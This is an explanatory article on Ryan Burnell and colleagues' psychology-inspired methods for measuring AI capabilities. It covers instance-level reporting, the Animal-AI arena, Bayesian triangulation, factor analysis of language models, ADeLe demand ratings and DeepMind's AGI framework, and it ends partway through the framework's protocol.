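# Ryan Burnell and the cognitive-science approach to measuring AI capabilities

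## Why Burnell and his colleagues turned to psychology to test AI

Ryan Burnell is a psychologist who studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers usually test a system on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. Since 2022, Burnell and a group of collaborators, most of them in Cambridge and Valencia, have argued that this percentage is a poor guide to what a system can do and does not show why it fails. Psychologists had long faced the same problem when testing people and animals, so the group set out to borrow their methods.

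Burnell was a psychology researcher before he worked on AI. His CV lists a doctorate in psychology from the University of Waikato in New Zealand and several papers on memory, including one on how memories that people no longer believe in can still affect them. In 2021, after a period at Imperial College London, he joined the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge to work on RECoG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence), which CFI describes as a two-year project with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. He spent part of 2023 at the Alan Turing Institute in London and then moved to Google DeepMind. His work there includes *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for comparing AI systems with people, ability by ability. AGI stands for artificial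 general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities. The notice for his Cambridge talk on the framework gives his current post as staff research scientist in the Gemini evaluations team.

His main collaborators had different skills. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had written *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a book on evaluating natural and artificial intelligence, and had already applied models from mental testing to machine-learning programs. Lucy Cheke, of Cambridge's psychology department, brought the experimental methods of animal psychology. She and Hernández-Orallo had helped create Animal-AI, a simulated arena for testing software with experiments designed for animals. Konstantinos Voudouris wrote Animal-AI tests of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. John Burden worked on the statistics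 that turn test results into estimates of ability.

### Performance and capability

The group's case rests on the distinction between performance and capability, which a test score does not separate. Performance is a system's score on particular instances (single test items, such as one arena with one reward in it), so it changes when the instances change. Capability is the level of demand that the system can cope with, which should stay the same whichever instances are used.

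*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 out of 100 trials. If the test also included 1,000 easy trials, with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent got all of those right, its score would rise from 50% to about 95%, even though it navigated no better than before.

Two systems can also get the same score but fail in very different ways. The paper describes two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in clear weather but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The owner of the first car can leave it in the garage on foggy days, but the owner of the second has no comparable precaution.

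To infer capability from performance, *Not a Number* adopts an idea that the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1937. The evaluator plots success against difficulty, and the difficulty at which the curve drops is the capability level. A thousand extra easy trials would add points to the left of the drop without moving it. The method requires someone to rate the difficulty of each instance and justify the rating.

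### Two traditions to borrow from

Psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, offers one approach to testing AI. Psychologists typically assess a patient with a battery, a large set of tests covering different abilities, and look at the pattern of scores rather than the total. Two people might both score 75% overall, one because of a memory deficit and the other because of trouble with executive function (planning and self-control). The pattern lets the psychologist predict which tasks each person will find hard, and it may suggest a cause.

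Psychometrics also has population methods, such as factor analysis and item response theory, which estimate abilities by comparing many test-takers. These methods work from the bottom up, judging how hard an instance is by which test-takers fail it. In their 2022 paper, Burnell's group wanted instead to work from the top down, deriving difficulty from properties of the task that are demanding according to existing theory, such as fog on a road. This has a practical advantage, because a developer with one new system to judge may have no population to compare it with.

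Researchers who study animal behaviour have always worked with few subjects, none of which can explain themselves. In a post for the Cambridge centre, Voudouris retells an account by the Victorian naturalist George Romanes of a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle and pressing the thumb-piece. The cat may have understood the mechanism, copied people, or found the trick by trial and error. A cat that understands latches should be able to open a slightly different door, while one that has only learned a routine will probably fail. If she has tied the routine to the door's colour, a new coat of paint might be enough to stop her. A control task is a variant of this kind, on which the rival explanations predict different results, so a few such tasks can rule out a good deal even with only one animal.

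The same reasoning applies to language models. Voudouris describes a test in which a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside. Several models correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate, which suggested that they could reason about other people's beliefs. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the models of the time still answered chocolate. This failure does not show how the models reached their original answers, but it greatly weakens the case that they were reasoning about the character's beliefs.

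### The 2023 article in *Science*

In April 2023 the group took its case to a wider audience in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), whose sixteen signatories included researchers from Google, DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and the Santa Fe Institute. The paper describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of the results showed that it misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. (Burnell's own summary, three months later, gives 34.7% for the women.) The same program would have a much higher accuracy if it were tested only on light-skinned faces.

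The article gives other examples. An image classifier was excellent at recognising ships and horses, but it relied on backgrounds and watermarks to do so. A breast-cancer system outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught, and its developers could not easily explain why. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, averaged scores across all of them, so understanding sports counted for as much as causal reasoning.

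Outsiders could do such breakdowns themselves if they had the results for each instance, but they rarely have them. The article cites an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. The article describes this analysis as recent, but it dates from 2018, five years earlier, before large language models dominated the field.

The authors draw up four guidelines:

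1. Break results down by features of the problem that theory or evidence links to success, and explain any averaging.
2. Build benchmarks that test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each instance with them.
3. Publish every recorded result, for each system on each instance.
4. Publish information about each instance, including its labels and annotated features, so that others can run their own analyses.

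They concede that all this has drawbacks. Labelling instances is laborious, and deciding which features matter takes expertise and sometimes new research. Detailed tables take up space, which conferences limit. Slicing data finely also makes false discoveries more likely, since some slice will look bad by chance, so they advise using large and varied test sets, correcting for multiple comparisons, and naming the important features in advance. Privacy will sometimes rule out releasing results at all. Researchers also have reasons to withhold results, since someone else might find flaws in their system or publish first.

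Burnell spoke more frankly about companies to VentureBeat that year. He said firms such as OpenAI clearly believed they had to keep the details of their models secret to stay competitive, and he did not think they were wrong. But he expected them to hide failures and pick flattering results. He wanted independent groups to have access, and he saw regulation as part of the solution.

The article has since become a standard reference. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) used it as one of seven "seminal works" that formed the starting point for a review of evaluation reporting. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites it for the point that explaining a difference between scores often requires data on individual instances. The project's shared repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but contributors don't have to include instance-level data.

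*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which pooled more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, shows what such records can reveal. One benchmark in the pool is meant to test basic deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? When the researchers grouped the questions by the pattern of models' successes and failures, the groups lined up with the correct answers. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, all the "sheep" questions into another, and the "mouse" and "cat" questions into a third. The models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name, which an average score would not show.

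Everyday practice has a long way to go. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, went through about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. (These numbers measure something other than the 4% did, so they cannot show whether matters have improved since.)

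Official evaluators have taken up the first half of the programme more readily than the second. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, to measure its components separately, and to consider construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In the United States, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on running and reporting such tests, for comment in January 2026. In a companion report, NIST tried out statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and estimated how difficult individual test items are.

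Canada's federal innovation department, ISED, is more cautious about releasing the tests themselves. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to report the purpose, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It illustrates uncertainty with a score of 83 right answers out of 100, which is compatible with anything from 74% to 89% on similar questions. But it advises evaluators to keep a large share of their test sets private, because developers may train new models on whatever becomes public, and the test would then measure memory. The *Science* guidelines do not address this problem, which Burnell raised in his July summary. The 2026 paper on item-level data proposes held-back test sets, access for verified researchers, and release after a delay. Evaluators might also reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy by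 publishing the score and task features for every instance while keeping the wording secret, which would still allow much of the analysis that Burnell's group wants.

### The Animal-AI arena and its 2019 competition

The *Science* article refers readers to *Not a Number* for how to make a breakdown. *Not a Number* tries the method on results from Animal-AI, which are detailed enough for the purpose. In Animal-AI, an agent moves about a three-dimensional arena with simulated physics. It receives the image in front of it, its own velocity and its current points, and can only move forwards, move backwards, turn left or turn right. Points fall over time, so delay lowers the score, and reaching a green reward ends the episode. Because the tasks involve no language, experiments designed for crows or infants transfer fairly directly.

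In 2019 the organisers ran the Animal-AI Olympics. Developers received the arena and the objects the organisers would use to build the tests, and knew that animals could solve the problems, but they did not see the tests until the competition was over. The competition had 300 tasks in three variations each, nearly all adapted from published animal experiments, ranging from fetching a visible object to using tools. Hiding the tests mattered because an agent that had practised on the exact arenas, like Romanes' cat with her one familiar door, could succeed without being able to solve unfamiliar problems.

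### *Not a Number*, step by step

The study covers 68 of the competing agents, most of them trained with deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with a neural network). It uses only 99 of the simplest tasks, partly because the agents did badly on anything harder. In these tasks, the agent has to fetch a reward in an open arena.

The researchers first listed task features, which are recorded properties of a task instance that may affect success. Before the analysis, they used theory to predict which features should matter. The reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent should affect success, but whether it was on the left or right and whether it was green or yellow should not. Including irrelevant features is useful because an agent that is sensitive to one has a weakness that nobody would have thought to look for.

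Next they labelled every instance by hand from the competition's records and checked the labels against the results. The reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it had the strongest correlations with success, while side and colour hardly mattered overall. The labelling also exposed gaps in the test set. Most rewards lay between 20 and 35 units from the agent, and none lay between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50. Distance was also correlated with whether the reward was in front or behind, which makes their effects harder to separate.

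Burnell and his colleagues then plotted each agent's results on what they called an agent characteristic grid. The axes are reward size and distance, and each cell shows how many instances had that combination and how often the agent succeeded on them. An agent named Ironbar did well almost everywhere. Two others, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall success rates but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close and failed as they became small and distant. Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across the grid. The researchers suggest that Juohmaru might be the better choice for real use, because its user would know when to trust it.

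Sparklemotion's results were not entirely erratic, though, because another grid showed that it did much better with rewards on one side than on the other (the left in the main text, but apparently the right in the appendix). Some of what looks like noise on the first grid may therefore be a side bias, since that grid didn't plot left against right, and "unpredictable" here means only that the plotted features don't predict the results.

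The grids also yield a single number for capability, which is the average of the success rates in all cells that contain instances. Many easy instances in one cell therefore count no more than a few instances in another. Across the 68 agents, this number correlated at 0.96 with the plain success rate, so using it would have changed little on the competition's own data. The authors argue that the two measures would diverge if the mix of instances changed. That follows from the arithmetic, provided that the cells are well filled, but the paper does not test it.

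In the final step, the researchers held back a quarter of the results and compared several ways of forecasting them. The last column below gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the actual result.

| Basis of the forecast | Wrong predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Average success of all agents | 48.0% | 24.8% |
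| Each agent's own average | 33.6% | 17.6% |
| Agent and all task features | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| Agent and the three relevant features | 20.6% | 15.4% |

Three features do nearly as well as the full set, which supports the theory-based choice of those three. The drop in wrong predictions from 33.6% to 19.7% probably overstates the benefit, since mean squared error improves by only about a sixth. The average of all agents also produces more wrong predictions than always guessing success, which could not happen if that method simply predicted the likelier outcome. Predictions from the averages were apparently random guesses in proportion to the success rate, while the models with features could predict the likelier outcome. The features still give some advantage on either measure, but the held-back results came from the same competition and the same agents, so they are weak evidence of how well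 the models would forecast results in a new kind of arena.

*Not a Number* acknowledges two limits of its approach. Labelling is laborious, and a grid shows only two features at once. If rain matters only when there is also fog and heavy traffic, separate grids may miss it. Tests of harder abilities can also depend on other skills. A test of object permanence may require the agent to travel to where it last saw the reward, and an agent that steers badly will fail however well it understands hidden objects. The paper's only advice for that case is to test within the range where the agent is known to steer well. A year later the group proposed the measurement layout, a network of equations that links task features and several abilities at once to the chance of success.

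## Bayesian triangulation: working out abilities from success and failure

An agent in the Animal-AI arena sees a reward disappear behind one of three walls and sets off, but never reaches it. The agent may not understand that the hidden reward still exists (object permanence), may have forgotten which wall it is behind, or may be unable to manage the ramps on the way. If the same agent handles difficult ramps when the reward is in plain view and does well on other memory tests, weak object permanence becomes the most likely cause.

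*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris, Burnell and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method. Bayesian triangulation infers several of an agent's abilities at once from its results on task instances that demand them in different combinations. It produces a cognitive profile of that single agent, consisting of its capabilities, its biases (such as a tendency to favour the right) and its reliability, a noise level that covers whatever the capabilities and biases don't explain.

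### Why the authors avoided population methods

Factor analysis and item response theory can also separate several abilities, but Burden and colleagues object that the resulting scales depend on which systems are tested. Under item response theory, a question's estimated difficulty can change when new questions are added, and a system's estimated ability can change when new systems are added, which is awkward in a field where new systems appear all the time. Burden and colleagues also don't want to call something a capability just because a statistical procedure extracted it from the data. As in *Not a Number*, they start from the demands of the task instead. Their approach requires a single agent to attempt many varied instances.

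The objection is weaker for language models than it was for arena agents, because there are now hundreds of models to compare. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* lists several projects from 2025 that do so, including one by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their original 28,632 questions. Testing agencies also routinely keep a scale steady by repeating some questions from one test to the next. Still, population methods rely on differences between test-takers, so they will not reveal a weakness that every system in the group shares, whereas a method that compares each system with the demands of the task could.

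### The measurement layout

The evaluator builds knowledge of the task into the equations of the measurement layout. The task features are known for each instance, while the elements of the profile are unknown and stay the same across instances. The equations connect both to the final result through unobserved intermediate quantities, such as the chance that the agent can see the reward and the chance that it can reach it.

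Linking functions are the equations that join the parts. To compare an ability with a demand, the evaluator subtracts the demand from the ability and converts the difference into a probability of success with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. The subtraction requires abilities and demands to have the same units. If distance is in metres, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres should reach about half of the rewards 20 metres away.

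The evaluator multiplies the two probabilities when a task needs both abilities, since good eyesight doesn't help an agent that cannot move. When one ability can make up for another, the evaluator adds them instead.

The layout for the 2019 competition has two capabilities, navigation and vision, plus a left-right bias and a noise level. In slightly simplified notation, the main equations are:

- Navigation success = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)
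- Vision success = σ(vision ability − size difficulty)
- Task success before noise = navigation success × vision success

Distance ranges from 0 to 5.3. Size difficulty ranges from 0 to 1.9 and is higher for smaller rewards. "Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 1 for one behind it, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right.

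Juohmaru, the agent that did worse as rewards became smaller and more distant, has average estimates of 2.50 for navigation and 0.92 for vision. Suppose a reward lies straight ahead at distance 1.5, with a size difficulty of 0.5. Navigation success is σ(2.50 − 1.5) = σ(1.0), or about 0.73. Vision success is σ(0.92 − 0.5) = σ(0.42), or about 0.60. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 44% chance of success. If the reward is directly behind the agent, the effective distance rises to 2.25, navigation success falls to σ(0.25), or 0.56, and the overall chance drops to 34%.

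The noise level then pulls the result towards a constant, which the paper sets to the agent's average failure rate without explaining why. With Juohmaru's noise level of 0.26, the two forecasts become about 45% and 37%.

These figures show how the equations work and are not the study's own forecasts. With the highest possible vision ability and the largest reward, the printed equations give a vision success probability of only σ(1.9), or 87%, so no agent could have a better chance of succeeding than that. Several agents succeeded 99% of the time. The printed equations may leave out a scaling factor, since the paper mentions that linking functions can rescale their inputs.

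### From results to a profile, and from a profile to predictions

Backward inference works from an agent's results to its capability profile. The calculation starts by treating every navigation ability between 0 and 5.3 as equally likely. For any candidate profile, the layout gives the probability of the pattern of successes and failures that the agent produced. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to profiles that make this pattern more likely. The result, called the posterior, is a range of plausible profiles with a weight for each.

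An exact calculation is rarely feasible, so the authors used PyMC, a statistical programming library, to draw 2,000 sample profiles per agent from the posterior. This took so little computing power that they ran everything on the free tier of Google Colab.

Forward inference uses the estimated abilities to predict the result on a new instance. The evaluator runs the instance's features through the layout with each sampled profile and averages the resulting probabilities. The worked case above used only Juohmaru's average estimates, so it ignored their uncertainty.

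The ability estimates are very uncertain. Juohmaru's navigation estimate is 2.50 with a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 2.65 and 1.53 before any results came in. For vision, the standard deviation shrank only from 0.55 to 0.44. Poor vision and poor navigation probably explain many of the same failures, and 69 instances were too few to tell them apart.

The estimates of bias are weaker still. The paper describes an agent called Koozyt Hiperdyne as strongly biased, at −0.78, but the standard deviation is 0.98, barely below the prior's 1. Sparklemotion's estimated bias is 0.01 ± 0.81, although it did much better on one side than the other in the grids in *Not a Number*.

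The contrast between Daydayup and AirbrainNM is clearer. They had nearly the same success rate, at 52% and 54%, but Daydayup's estimates are 3.48 ± 1.26 for navigation and 0.74 ± 0.46 for vision, while AirbrainNM's are 1.50 ± 0.70 and 1.32 ± 0.40. The margins are wide, but the results suggest that Daydayup struggled mainly with small rewards and AirbrainNM with distant ones. Ironbar, at the top of the table, has estimates close to the maximum for both abilities, which means only that these tasks were not hard enough to reach its limits.

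To check the predictions, the researchers held out a random 20% of the 69 instances, inferred each agent's profile from the rest, and forecast the missing results. They did this 15 times with different splits. They judged the forecasts by the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

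For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layouts beat forecasts based on each agent's own average. Outside that range, there was little room for improvement. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, always forecasting 99% already gives a Brier score of about 0.01.

An agent's average performance is a weak baseline, though. *Not a Number* had already beaten it with models that used task features and no theory of abilities, and the 2023 paper does not compare its layouts with such a model. The test is therefore evidence that task features improve forecasts, but not that describing an agent in terms of navigation and vision improves them further.

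### Thirty simulated agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition's agents, so the competition data cannot show whether the inferred profiles are right. For a second test, the authors made up agents whose abilities they did know. They took the tasks from O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), a battery that Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, had built from experiments on people and animals. The full battery has over 13,000 instances that require object permanence and more than 250,000 simpler ones. The 2023 study used 2,188 in all, with three types of hidden-object test:

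- **Cup tasks** come from a test battery for primates. A reward drops out of sight behind a barrier, and the agent has to choose the right ramp to reach it. An agent that takes the wrong ramp cannot go back.
- **Grid tasks** hide the reward in one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- **Chick tasks** come from an experiment with day-old chicks. The reward rolls away, the lights go out, and in the dark the reward veers off to one side and ends up behind a barrier. When the lights come back on, only one side has anything large enough to hide it.

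The remaining instances are controls. Some repeat the same set-ups with transparent barriers or shallow holes, so the reward always stays visible. An agent that fails these too may just have trouble with ramps.

The authors then split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents by writing a rule for each and generating results at random from the rule. Agent 6, for example, passed 95% of instances, but only 10% of those with lava. Team B knew the battery but not the rules. It received the results, wrote a layout with seven capabilities (object permanence, memory, vision, and dealing with flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava), and tried to work out each agent's abilities. In this layout, the demand on object permanence increases with the number of hiding places, and object permanence also depends on memory.

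Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness. For Agent 6, it estimated a lava ability of 0.08, close to the 10% in the rule. Dependencies between abilities in the layout caused some confusion. For example, Team B rated Agent 17, which had object permanence but a poor memory, slightly low on both.

The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for each ability on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-hand column covers the 13 agents whose rules used only features that Team B had put in its layout.

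| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents with modelled features |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

An error of 0.28 is large. Guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly over the scale, and a larger one if they bunched at the two ends. Estimates of object permanence were much better when the layout included everything that mattered, but estimates of vision got worse, so having the right features does not guarantee a good estimate of every ability.

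Agent 23 followed a rule that made it pass the navigation and cup tasks and fail the others. Team B had not included task type in its layout, so the team wrongly concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. The conclusion was reasonable because the cup tasks were the only hidden-object tests without platforms. A cup task with a platform would have distinguished between the two explanations.

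Yet the forecasts for Agent 23 were excellent, with a Brier score of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for forecasts based on its average performance. A layout can predict well within a battery even if it attributes the failures to the wrong cause. That error will matter once the agent meets tasks in which platforms and hidden objects no longer appear together.

Forecasts based on the layouts were better than those based on the agent's average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, equally good for four and worse for five. Those five all had high success rates. Agent 1 passed every instance, so its average gave perfect forecasts, while the layout-based forecasts were off by about 15 percentage points. Burden and colleagues suggest this is because the calculation starts with few assumptions about an agent's ability and can never completely rule out failure, but a ceiling in the equations is a more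 likely cause. Agent 1 had passed all of the roughly 1,750 instances used to estimate its profile, which should have outweighed almost any starting assumptions. Its memory estimate is 4.8, the highest in the results, yet the printed equation converts that to only a 69% chance of remembering a reward hidden for four seconds.

The researchers also argue that the layouts would stay accurate if someone removed the easy instances, while forecasts from the average would get much worse. They did not test this, although it is the main practical reason for measuring capability rather than performance.

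### The two fraudsters

Team A built two agents to look as if they had object permanence without having it. These "fraudsters" went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This works in the cup and grid tasks because the reward stays where it disappeared. It fails in some of the chick tasks, where the reward changes course in the dark and heading for the spot where it was last seen takes the agent into lava.

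Only 36 of the 2,188 instances were chick tasks that tested object permanence. Agent 15 succeeded exactly when the trick worked, for an overall success rate of 99%. Agent 16 was less consistent and reached 94%. Team B credited both with object permanence, estimating their ability at the top of the scale with practically the same narrow margin of uncertainty as for the flawless Agent 1.

That narrow margin is worrying. The paper advises evaluators to treat a wide margin as a sign that they have too few instances or have left out an ability or a bias. But an ability or a bias can still be missing when the margin is narrow, because the calculation assumes the layout is correct. This layout did not include an agent that goes to where it last saw the reward, so the calculation counted every success as evidence of object permanence.

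The authors suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. An evaluator could also record whether the reward moved after the agent lost sight of it, and add many more instances in which it did. Both remedies require somebody to think of the trick beforehand, as with the control tasks for Romanes' cat. Adding more instances of the existing kinds would not have helped.

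The simulated agents never moved through an arena. Team A generated their results from rules and chance, and the rules gave them clear strengths and weaknesses, mostly tied to recorded features such as lava or ramps. The test therefore shows that the method can often recover abilities from results when the abilities exist in roughly the form that the layout assumes. It leaves open whether the method would work on a trained neural network, which may have nothing that corresponds to "object permanence" or "memory" as separate quantities. Real agents with known abilities would make a better test, but the authors say that a varied population of them would be extremely difficult to create.

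### Later tests with real agents and children

Researchers have since returned to real agents. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) presented a new version of the arena and ran several agents on all 900 of its tasks. One of the agents was Dreamer-v3, a deep reinforcement learning system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses those predictions to choose actions.

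In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Voudouris, Liu and colleagues compared Dreamer-v3 and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with children on three object-permanence tasks. They also included agents that acted at random and agents that followed simple fixed rules, whose results indicate roughly how well a player can do without understanding hidden objects. Only the children showed robust object permanence. Dreamer-v3's failure is more surprising than PPO's, because one might expect a system that learns to predict its surroundings to keep track of things it can no longer see.

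## Ability profiles for language models and the comparison with people

Burden, Voudouris and the others could write their measurement layouts by hand because the Animal-AI arena contains only a few kinds of problem. A language model can attempt almost any task that can be written as text, so its profile needs a longer list of abilities and a quicker way to identify which tasks require them. Burnell first tried to derive the list from test results. His former colleagues in Cambridge and Valencia later chose the list in advance and had a language model label the tasks. Burnell's team at Google DeepMind also chose a list in advance, but proposed measuring each system against people.

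### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the published scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The models included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, along with early models from Cohere, Anthropic and AI21. The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of tasks on which the same models did well and the same models did badly, and they treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability, or factor. Burnell labelled each task with the ability it seemed to require, which helped the team name the factors.

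Three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation in scores: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Larger models tended to do better on all three. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50), so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

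Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. One standard index of fit was 0.70, where researchers usually look for at least 0.90. A Bayesian version of the analysis produced much the same groups, but it used the same 29 models. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest InstructGPT models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next model scored 1.04, and the other 26 scored between −0.60 and 0.61. The factor may partly reflect whatever OpenAI had done to those two InstructGPT models.

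Later studies found other structures. A 2026 note by the ADeLe Team, the group behind the rival method described below, cites one analysis that found a single general factor and another that found two. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a further study with two factors, one of which contributed to every benchmark. The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis misses any ability that nearly all the models share or nearly all lack, so the factors change as new models replace old ones. But the later studies used different benchmarks as well as different models, so they do not show how much of the change came from the models. Burnell and his co-authors had warned that the factors depend on which tasks the analysis includes.

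### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from the questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated each of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Burden are co-authors, but Burnell is not. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

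Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and three sample questions for every level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

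Labelling by hand had been the most laborious part of the group's earlier methods. Here GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did nearly all the labelling, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

To measure one ability, the evaluator discards every instance that demands more of another ability, plots the success rate on the remaining instances at each level of demand, and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This method uses Thurstone's idea from 1937 and adds a written scale of difficulty. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of the 3,785 usable instances for knowledge of the natural sciences correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the model's score would fall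 below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

The filter does not fully separate one ability from another. It removes a level-4 science question that needs level-5 logic, but keeps one that needs level-4 logic. A model with good knowledge and poor logic could therefore get too low a score for knowledge. Bayesian triangulation is meant to estimate how much each ability contributed to the model's errors, whereas ADeLe fits each ability's curve separately.

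Ability estimates at the top of the scale are also uncertain. The strongest of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the battery correctly, and the best models still had some success at level 5. To make the curves fall, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight. Any ability estimate above 5 depends heavily on that choice. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since, and the battery will need harder questions to measure their limits.

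In the profiles, knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better on understanding other minds, although only about 300 instances tested this ability.

ADeLe can also be used to evaluate benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those their questions demand, and counted an ability as measured only if the questions covered a good range of levels. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, which means that no ability was both claimed and measured. One, a set of civil service exam questions, is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but the questions also require considerable knowledge and comprehension, so a low score could have several causes. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform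 on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that researchers who disagreed about whether AI can reason had often used tests that demanded very different levels of reasoning, and that both sides were partly right.

### How well the ratings predict success

The simplest forecast compares a system's ability profile with a question's demands. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

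For their main test, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained it to predict each model's successes from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing and always forecasting the model's average score both give 0.5.

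The forest scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. A language model trained to forecast from the questions' text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new ones. It took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds for the forest on a laptop chip. The forest's probabilities were off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

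These results are better than those of the Animal-AI studies, since the forecasts stayed accurate on unfamiliar material and beat a serious rival. But the forest used the ratings of the questions, not the 18 ability estimates. Its success shows that the scales describe questions well, but leaves open whether a language model has 18 matching abilities. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales were enough for comparable forecasts. The ADeLe Team has since said that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as someone tests how well they predict results.

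### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the framework that Burnell led at DeepMind, compares AI systems with people. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The team took the list from research on people and calls it a starting point.

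Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system** on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system can have trained on them, and an outside party should check them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
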